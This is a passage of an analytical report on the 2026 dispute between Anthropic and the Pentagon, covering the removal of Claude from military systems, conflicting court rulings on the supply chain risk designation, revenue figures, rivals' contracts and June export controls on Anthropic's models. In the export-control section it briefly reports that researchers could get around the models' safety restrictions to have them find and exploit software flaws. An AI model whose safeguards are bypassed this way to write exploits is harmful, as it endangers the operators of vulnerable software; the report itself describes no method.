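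Some agencies took only temporary steps. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance is received", and the federal court for the Northern District of California could not find a final decision by the health department, the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission or NASA. An agency that suspends a product rather than cancelling it can comply with an order and still resume use easily.

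Within weeks some agencies wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On April 7 the company announced an initiative to use the unreleased model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials about Mythos, and it then gave some government partners access. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. The Northern District of California cites news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to deploy it.

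The National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department, so if those reports are right, part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model about six weeks after Davies ordered the old ones removed. The reports do not establish which networks the agency used or whether it had an exemption. Using Mythos to look for flaws in software also carries different risks from relying on Claude to help plan a strike. But the government gave the court no evidence explaining why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

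The ban also covered Anthropic's later models, and Mythos tested almost at once whether officials were willing to go without them.

### Anthropic's offer to help with the transition

Amodei first offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude before Hegseth made any threat. Hegseth's order nevertheless required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful.

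Anthropic had reasons to cooperate. Sudden withdrawal during a war could have endangered troops, exposed the company to legal action and supported the claim that it was untrustworthy. It would also have made a later return less likely. Anthropic would have gained little by refusing, because the military could run its deployed copies of Claude without the company's help. Musk was in a stronger position when he threatened to retire the Dragon spacecraft, because NASA cannot fly it without SpaceX.

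The Pentagon's experience shows how long it takes to leave a supplier that does not resist. A supplier that withdrew its engineers, or whose model ran only on its own servers, could have made the switch slower and more dangerous.

### Conflicting accounts of when use ended

On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago", and the remaining classified work would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported. Michael did not explain what he was counting. If he was counting systems or tasks, the last tenth could have included some of the hardest.

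Sankar said on October 11 that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact. The Pentagon also said in October that it had stopped using Claude, but sources told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven days before that statement. If the sources were right, Michael's account of Maven was wrong or incomplete.

The accounts might describe different things. Maven serves many commands, and most of them could have switched models by the summer while a few kept using Claude. Or Palantir could have sent new requests to other models and left an old copy of Claude installed. Anthropic could not reach that copy, so it would have remained until someone deleted it. Staff who saw Claude on a list of available models, or used a tool that still depended on it, might then have told a reporter that it was still in Maven.

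The public evidence does not settle which account is correct. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and Sankar's company sells Maven, so both had an interest in describing a smooth transition. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and the public cannot tell how much of the system they could see. An inventory of which models each Maven installation ran, and when staff last used them, would resolve the disagreement, but the Pentagon is unlikely to release one for a classified system.

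### Users' opinions of the replacements

According to Sankar, the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models that anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Application developers choose among them. Michael said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both".

In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor and Michael could both have been right at the time. OpenAI and xAI improved their models over the next six months, while the military's copies of Claude stayed the same unless the military installed new ones. If those copies dated from before the ban, Michael's users were comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. Grok's speed doesn't show that its answers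 were correct, and correctness matters more than speed in choosing a target.

Opinions of GenAI.mil were mixed too. One official told Vincent that they used the platform for everything they could and would only look at staff work that had been run through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude privately and said that 20 minutes with it at home equalled four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform rather than the models on it. Users of GenAI.mil could not build agents, connect their own programs to a model or let it work in their inboxes, and Claude would have been less useful under the same limits.

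Sankar's claim of no operational impact is hard to reconcile with the official's statement to Reuters that colleagues had gone back to searching data in Excel. Sankar may have meant that no military operation suffered, which could be true even if many people worked more slowly. The Pentagon has not published a comparison of the old and new models on the same military tasks, so the only evidence about quality is a few opinions, mostly from people with a stake in the answer.

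### How late the removal was, and what it cost

Hegseth set a deadline of August 27. Two weeks after that date, about a tenth of the classified work had not moved. If Sankar was right that the replacement was complete by October 11, it took at most 226 days, about a quarter longer than the 181 Hegseth had allowed. In that case, it was at most 12 days late by the second memo's deadline of September 29. Michael had forecast that it would be finished at the end of September, a day after that deadline.

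This overrun was small compared with those in telecom networks, where American carriers were still replacing Huawei equipment years after their first deadlines. But the Pentagon had advantages that another agency might lack. Its deployed copies of Claude kept working, Anthropic cooperated, several rivals wanted the business, and the department's most senior officials were watching. The main complications were the war and that no other model had been ready.

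No one has published the full cost of removing Claude. It would include Palantir's work on Maven, security tests of the new models, contractors' searches of their own products for Claude, and the hours that staff spent rebuilding tools or doing by hand what Claude had done. It would also include any mistakes that better or more familiar software would have prevented. Contractors may recover some of their expenses by charging more on later contracts, where nobody will be able to identify those expenses. The $200 million limit on Anthropic's agreement does not indicate the cost of removal, because it is the most the Pentagon would have paid to use Claude.

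Without a total, we cannot tell whether enforcing the threat was worth it for the government as a whole. Hegseth evidently thought it was, but programme offices and contractors did most of the work. In the bargaining model, an official will sometimes enforce a threat that does the government more harm than good when others do most of the work.

Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with its maker, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. Palantir came to a similar view. Sankar said the company had been "stuck in the middle" of the dispute and had since worked hard to let customers switch models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic*). If that work succeeds, the Pentagon could remove the next model from Maven more quickly.

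## Court rulings on whether the designation was lawful

While the Pentagon was moving its work off Claude, two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about whether it had lawfully designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon had lawfully excluded a product it could not fully rely on.

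### Why there were two cases

The Pentagon had used two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge under FASCSA, so Anthropic petitioned that court on March 9 (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Section 3252 does not require a particular court. Anthropic challenged the designation under that section in California on the same day, along with the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

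The two statutes also define risk differently. Section 3252 concerns "an adversary" who may "otherwise subvert" a system, while FASCSA concerns "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" one. "Subvert" suggests an enemy working in secret, but a supplier could arguably manipulate its own product openly by deciding what the product will refuse to do.

| Date in 2026 | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
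|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| March 26 | Judge blocks the government's actions for now | |
| April 2 | Government appeals to the Ninth Circuit | |
| April 8 | | Court refuses to suspend the exclusion |
| May 19 | | Hearing |
| July 30 | Hearing | |
| August 27 | Judgment for Anthropic on most claims | |
| September 25 | | Judgment for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
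| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

### Opposite interim rulings in the spring

Both courts first had to decide what should happen while the cases went on. Judge Rita Lin's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* stopped the government from carrying out the president's order, Hegseth's order or the Section 3252 designation. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency halt to her ruling, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided its own case.

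Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. The court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to keeping judges out of the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the order, which traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. The same three judges later decided the case.

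The two courts differed in both tone and result. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted that Lin had called the Pentagon's conduct "Orwellian". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Anthropic won back its civilian and private business, but that the FASCSA exclusion still kept military contractors from using its models on defence contracts.

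### The California ruling on retaliation

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the second point, but it argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation are not protected speech. The Northern District of California disagreed, because Anthropic was discussing how far the government should go in using advanced AI, which is a matter of public concern.

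Lin relied mostly on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Emil Michael wrote in his memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin found that the government had not proved this. The Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern in two years under Anthropic's restrictions, and it first mentioned one after newspapers had reported the dispute.

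Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under a test from the 1968 Supreme Court case *Pickering*, they weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in working efficiently. Lin thought the test did not apply, because a customer cannot forbid other companies to deal with a supplier, but she found that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. When she asked the government's lawyer at the July hearing about a contract ended solely to stop criticism of the president, he would not say whether that would violate the First Amendment (Parloff 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*).

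### The limits of Section 3252

The Northern District of California also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. Judge Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its position openly, and the government conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining ground for the designation was a lack of trust. Lin reasoned that if this were enough, the statute would hardly limit a secretary, who could designate any supplier he found difficult.

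The Pentagon also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his letters to Congress left out the required discussion of alternatives. The Pentagon's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, did the assessment instead. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

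Lin also found fault with the designation under the Fifth Amendment. Section 3252 does not require advance notice, but the Constitution can require it when the government both damages a domestic company's reputation and takes away its right to compete for contracts. Notice might have changed the result. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could have explained that it has no access to deployed copies.

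The government won on some points. Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked constitutional authority to issue his order, and the five agencies that had taken only temporary steps defeated a claim under administrative law.

### What the California order left the Pentagon free to do

The Northern District of California's judgment struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban, and the injunction was to stop agencies from carrying out the president's order. The court did not order anyone to use Claude. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

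Whether an agency could lawfully drop Claude therefore depended on its reason. It could do so because a rival was cheaper or better, but not to carry out an order meant to punish Anthropic for its speech. Several agencies said they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping", but they had cut off Claude within hours or days of the president's post and had cited the post as the reason.

The judgment also left the FASCSA exclusion in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

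### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They held that a person can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. The government therefore did not have to explain why an American company would commit sabotage, the problem that had defeated its case in California.

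The D.C. Circuit majority found that Anthropic could manipulate Claude through training. It described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a set of principles the company wrote, and quoted Amodei's statement that this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Because Anthropic trains every new version, it can influence what each one will refuse. In the majority's view, this matters even though the company cannot access a copy already on a military network, because the military will want newer versions and Anthropic will have shaped those too.

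The court then cited the government requests that Claude had refused and the dispute over its use in a military operation as evidence that this control could interfere with government work. It concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk.

This evidence looks weaker beside the facts in the California order, which show that Anthropic had helped fix the refusals and did not object to the operation. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Pentagon had reasonable grounds for concern, which is much easier to show than a likelihood that Anthropic would interfere.

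FASCSA allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority held that the Pentagon could end its dealings with Anthropic entirely. That fits the majority's view of the risk, since a promise in a contract would not change how Anthropic had trained the model.

The Pentagon had relied on FASCSA's urgent-case exception to the notice requirement. The court treated an error in the notice as harmless and found no violation of due process, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let it contest them afterwards. Lin had been much stricter about the errors under Section 3252, excusing an error only if it clearly had no bearing on the decision. She thought Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

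### Judge Henderson's dissent and the narrower reading

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision. She and the majority disagreed over whether Anthropic met FASCSA's definition of a supply chain risk, and there is a good case that it did not.

The phrase "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts: sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, and extracting data. Courts often read a general term at the end of a list as covering other things of the same kind. On that reading, a supplier that openly sells a product with known limits is not manipulating it, and a buyer who dislikes the limits can buy from another supplier.

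*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's own words show it had other threats in mind when it passed FASCSA. Congress passed the law a year after banning Kaspersky, when its members were worried about foreign governments reaching American systems through their suppliers.

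The majority's textual reply is that Congress put "maliciously" in front of one item on the list but not in front of "manipulate", which suggests it chose not to require a bad motive there. Congress also wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". Neither reading is absurd. A court that looks mainly at the separate words will probably side with Katsas, while one that looks at the list as a whole has reason to side with Henderson.

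Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the wide reading every one of them can "manipulate" its product in the majority's sense. The definition then covers almost every developer, and the real limits are the secretary's findings that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. Courts defer heavily to such findings. Under the narrow reading, the Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude, but it would need some other power to keep the model out of its contractors' work.

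### Speech or a refused contract term

The two courts disagreed most directly about the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting more AI regulation. Lin had found that the refusal would not have led to the same punishment if the company had kept quiet.

The order of events leaves unclear whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term or to its public statements. Hegseth threatened the designation over the term at a meeting on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused it, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But Amodei had already criticised the government's position in the press before that meeting, and Anthropic's refusal was itself a public statement. The best evidence would be how the government treated a supplier that refused the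 same term privately, but no such case is on record.

The courts may have disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was judging a designation along with the president's post and the ban on all commercial dealings. The post and the ban went far beyond what a contract dispute would call for. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. An official can also want to drop a supplier because of its terms and to humiliate it for its statements. Still, both designations rested largely on the same memo by Michael, and the courts drew opposite conclusions from it.

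### Dependence as evidence for both sides

Anthropic cited the six months of continued use as evidence against the Pentagon's claim of urgency. Lin also found no urgency, because the Pentagon had tested the versions it was running and controlled when it would install new ones.

The government can reply that FASCSA requires urgency in the use of the power, and that the notice provision does not require all use of the product to stop at once. The D.C. Circuit described the risk as the "continued integration" of Claude into military systems. If each month of new integration makes the model harder to remove, the Pentagon has a reason to halt new purchases immediately and remove existing copies slowly.

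That reply is a better reason for a phase-out than for skipping notice. The Pentagon could have told its offices to stop adding Claude to new systems while Anthropic used its 30 days to respond. It did not need a designation to pause its own purchases, though without one, contractors might have kept building with the model for another month.

Lin also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, since a company could not be both essential to national security and a danger to it. This is too strong as a general claim, because the more an army relies on a supplier, the more damage that supplier can do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised her for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical" vendor keeps control over lawful uses. But an army's dependence on a supplier does not make the supplier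 more likely to interfere.

The two threats conflict if officials feared that Anthropic would secretly poison a model, because forcing it to build one for the military would then have been reckless. If officials were instead worried about the limits that Anthropic openly sets, the threats are consistent, since forcing the company to remove those limits would have solved the problem. The threat to commandeer Claude is therefore strong evidence against a designation under Section 3252, which Lin read as requiring covert hostility, but weak evidence against one under FASCSA as the D.C. Circuit reads it.

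Dependence also counted against Anthropic in April, when the D.C. Circuit cited the military's need for "vital AI technology" as a reason not to interfere. Courts may therefore be less willing to protect a supplier from its government customer when the supplier's product is more important to a war.

### Outside support and the request for a rehearing

Fifteen groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one person, Joel Thayer, filed for the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries and retired senior officers, a separate group of former national security officials, and former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta. People who have run the military can judge better than most whether an exclusion like this makes it safer, but their experience is less useful for interpreting the word "manipulate" in a statute. The briefs supporting Anthropic did not persuade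 the majority.

Technology companies worried about their own position. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and two other trade groups backed Anthropic in a joint brief (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). After the ruling, CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now counted as a supply chain risk and that contractors faced more uncertainty.

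On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case with all its judges. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier cases and with Lin's judgment.

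A recent D.C. Circuit ruling may help it. On August 18, in a lawsuit by Hesai, the court held that the Pentagon should have given notice before listing the company as a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that ruling nine days later. The full court could find that the ruling doesn't apply here, because FASCSA expressly allows delayed notice in urgent cases.

The full court had not announced a decision on the petition by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they are better evidence of the judges' willingness to step in than of how they would read this statute.

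### How legal uncertainty changes a threat

A government that expects to lose in court may still carry out its threat, because it keeps part of the benefit. Suppose an agency's switching cost is 450, as in the example where it had prepared a substitute of lower quality. It gains 300 from having a supplier that accepts its terms and another 300 from the warning that exclusion sends to other suppliers. If a court strikes down the designation, the agency loses the value of the warning but can still use the new supplier. It should therefore enforce the threat if it thinks its chance of winning is better than even, since 300 plus half of 300 is 450. If its switching cost were below 300, it could enforce the threat even if it were sure to lose.

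A lawsuit can protect mostly the supplier's sales outside government, because a judge will rarely make an agency keep buying. In the earlier example, the supplier stood to lose 720 in direct sales and 360 in sales to contractors, so a lawsuit would protect only the 360. If conceding would cost the supplier 810, it should concede when it sees more than a one-in-four chance that the wider ban will survive, and refuse and sue when it sees a lower chance.

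A government can finish excluding a supplier before the courts decide whether the exclusion was legal, unless a judge suspends it first. Lin blocked the wider ban 17 days after Anthropic sued, which protected much of Anthropic's private business. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule. By then, according to Michael, most of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models, so a victory for Anthropic would have removed the designation without bringing back most of that work.

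Uncertainty can also increase the supplier's losses, because customers have to act before the law is settled. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not require contractors to stop altogether, but one with a large defence business may prefer to give up a useful tool rather than argue about where it was allowed to use it.

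If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon's next threat of this kind will be more credible. Officials would know that they can exclude a domestic AI company for refusing a contract term they consider essential, without proving that the company intends harm. They would also know from Lin's judgment that a ban on private dealings is likely to fail, and that publicly insulting the company strengthens its case. A future secretary would be wise to cite only the contract term and rely on FASCSA to exclude the company.

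## Evidence from money and contracts on who gained bargaining power

Anthropic's finances and its rivals' contracts are better evidence than the court rulings of who gained bargaining power in the dispute. The Pentagon threatened to cancel a contract that Anthropic hardly needed, but the company stood to lose much more business from its other customers.

### The contract beside Anthropic's revenue

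Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. The table compares that with the company's quarterly revenue, using share prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The revenue figure for early 2026 is an estimate based on the 144% growth that followed.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | $25 million as a share |
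|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.8% |
| January to March 2026 | About $4.8 billion | 0.5% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 0.2% |
| July to September 2026 | $17 billion | 0.15% |

These shares are upper limits, because the Pentagon could have spent at most $200 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in that amount about every 26 hours. Price cuts and discounts alone reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, three times the contract's maximum.

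In February, when Hegseth made his threat, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, according to Particle News. The contract was worth at most 0.7% of that, and a company would rarely abandon a limit it had publicly defended to save such a small share of its sales.

Money mattered even less to the Pentagon, which stood to lose time and performance instead. In July 2025 it had also signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling.

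### What Anthropic told the court it could lose

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes two forecasts that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave a federal court in March. Rao expected that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone might be at risk. Across the whole business, he said, the government's actions could cost Anthropic "multiple billions of dollars" that year.

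The direct contract could have brought in only about $100 million a year, so Rao must have expected at least that much more from contractors or new military business. Even $900 million would have been less than 3% of the roughly $33 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

The larger forecast depended on how other companies would interpret the government's orders. Rao said the forecast accounted for how likely each customer was to "take a maximal reading", meaning to assume that it had to drop Claude completely. A customer that pays $40 million a year and has a one-in-four chance of leaving would therefore add $10 million to the forecast loss. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would have been over a fifth of Anthropic's annual revenue at February's rate, which might have been enough to make the wider threat effective.

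Anthropic had been much more reassuring to its customers. On March 5, four days before the company sued, Amodei wrote that the designation left "the vast majority of our customers" unaffected. Both he and Rao could have been right, because Amodei was describing what the Pentagon's letter legally covered and Rao was predicting what nervous customers would do. But each also had a reason for his emphasis, since Amodei wanted to keep customers and a company seeking an injunction has to show that it will suffer harm that money cannot later repair.

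The D.C. Circuit agreed in April that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" but still refused to suspend the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

### Losses and gains on record

The losses on record are much smaller than the forecasts. One is the partner that switched models for its Food and Drug Administration contract. More than 100 business customers reconsidered their contracts, and negotiations over a $50 million deal stalled, according to *Google-backed scientists push judge to lift Anthropic’s US supply-chain risk label*, a brief market summary. Those customers may still stay, and the deal may still close.

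Seven months after the ban, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). American securities law discourages companies from describing a harm that has already happened as only a risk, so this wording suggests that the losses were not yet material. The evidence is weak, because lawyers write such warnings as broadly as they can.

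Anthropic also warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Such protections could hurt Anthropic even without an immediate loss of revenue. For example, a customer might pay full price but insist on a right to cancel if the government widens its ban, so Anthropic could no longer rely on that income.

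Fast growth can also hide a large loss. If the dispute cost Anthropic $1 billion in the second quarter, its revenue would have grown by 165% without the dispute rather than 144%, and nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference. But Particle News notes that Anthropic was short of computing capacity that spring. When a company can't serve everyone who wants its product, losing a customer costs it less because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else.

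Anthropic also gained customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the president's ban, which suggests that some people liked Anthropic's refusal. But consumer downloads bring in little money compared with business contracts, and the attention might have faded quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom's office later promoted a partnership that gave California's agencies and local governments a 50% discount on Claude, according to a headline in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

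Rao had also warned that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence, but they did not. A funding round in late May valued Anthropic at about $965 billion, and the company was worth $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on November 19 (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

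This evidence doesn't prove Rao's larger forecast wrong, because he was describing what could happen if all of the government's actions stood, and the court in California blocked most of them on March 26. Anthropic's later growth shows that the company could easily withstand the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, but it shows much less about how a lasting ban on all dealings with military contractors would have affected it.

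### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic supported every lawful use for national security except the two it wanted barred. Its rivals accepted the Pentagon's general term, though OpenAI and Google also got some written language on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

xAI agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems in February, before Hegseth met Amodei. It has published no exceptions like Anthropic's.

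OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the ban and published parts of it the next day. The agreement let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It listed existing surveillance laws and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This limit was weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't ban such weapons. The military could therefore build one that complied with OpenAI's contract but broke Anthropic's proposed rule. OpenAI said the contract fixed the rules in force when it signed, so a later change in policy would not loosen them.

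Many users and some OpenAI employees objected, and chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic. On March 2 he announced an amendment under which the military would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

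The Pentagon had reportedly asked Anthropic a few days earlier to allow analysis of this kind of data. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in OpenAI's amendment leave room for surveillance that happens as a by-product of something else, which may be why the Pentagon could accept the amendment. The Pentagon was also in a weaker bargaining position by then, because it had just promised to remove the only model running on its classified networks, and a public break with OpenAI would have left it with very few replacements.

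Google signed a classified agreement in April. The Information reported that the agreement allowed any lawful government purpose and included a statement that the parties did not intend the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Such a statement is harder to enforce than a ban. The agreement gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions, and Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

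| | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Supplier's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's request | No mass domestic surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons | Contract limits, but no access to deployed copies |
| xAI, February | No published exception | No published exception | None published |
| OpenAI, first version | Existing law applies | Barred where law or policy requires human control | Its own safeguards, on cloud servers |
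| OpenAI, as amended | No intentional surveillance, including with bought data | Same | Same |
| Google, April | Not intended without human oversight | Not intended without human oversight | No veto over lawful decisions |

OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud and run its own safeguards on them. If the Pentagon's main fear had been that a supplier might interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. The Pentagon signed anyway, which suggests that it cared more about who decides which uses are acceptable.

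### A clause to make the government's rights irrevocable

A week after the ban, the General Services Administration proposed a standard clause for AI bought through its government-wide contracts. The clause would require vendors to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose. It would also prohibit a system from refusing to answer because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

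The clause would have changed the bargaining before any dispute began. An agency with an irrevocable licence for all lawful uses would not have needed to threaten a supplier to get them, and the supplier could not have threatened to withdraw permission once the agency depended on the model. Every vendor would have faced the same term, so none could have won business by accepting it when a rival would not.

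But the licence would not make a supplier develop a good next version, and software on the supplier's own servers stops working if nobody maintains it. Training also shapes many of a model's refusals, so a vendor might have to build a separate version to comply. Some vendors might decide not to sell to the federal government, which would leave agencies with fewer substitutes.

The agency took comments on the clause until April 3 and left it out of the contract update it was written for. As of April 2026, the clause was still a proposal and did not bind any vendor.

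### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, the Commerce Department put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

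According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safety restrictions. A user could then have the models find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. The official reason was therefore a security weakness, not Anthropic's contract terms. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon asked for the letter.

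Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice because it had no quick way to identify them. It disabled both models for everyone, including Americans whom the letter did not restrict. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published the order, so customers and other developers at first had to rely on Anthropic's description.

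The department's legal grounds were new. It cited its power over emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It had never before controlled a model itself, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces). It also treated remote access as an export, although it had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power.

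On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. By the end of the month, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

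Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. His announcement, quoted by Fox Business, referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models could reach the wrong users. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on July 1, including through its coding tool, Claude Code. Customers had been without it for 19 days.

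Anthropic therefore changed how it ran its models within three weeks of the June order, which it never did in response to the February threat. One reason is that the concession was easier to make, because closing a security hole fits what Anthropic says about itself, while dropping its limits on surveillance would have contradicted it. Anthropic also had more revenue at risk in June. Around the start of that month, it reported revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. If the suspension cost it just over 8% of that, it lost more in 19 days than the Pentagon contract could have paid in two years. The actual loss is not public, and many customers could have used an older Claude model during the suspension.

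The order also burdened the government less than a removal would have. No agency had to replace an installed product, and Lutnick could end the controls with a letter. Most of the burden fell on others. Customers lost tools they had built into their work, and organisations that defend critical infrastructure went two weeks without a model that could help them find weaknesses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that other companies had to consider how to check the nationality of everyone who used their AI.

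### Whether the state won or the threat failed

The government has a good case that it won. It got rid of a term it disliked, and several competitors were willing to take over. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). If one of its new suppliers asks for an unwelcome limit, the Pentagon can turn to others that already have access.

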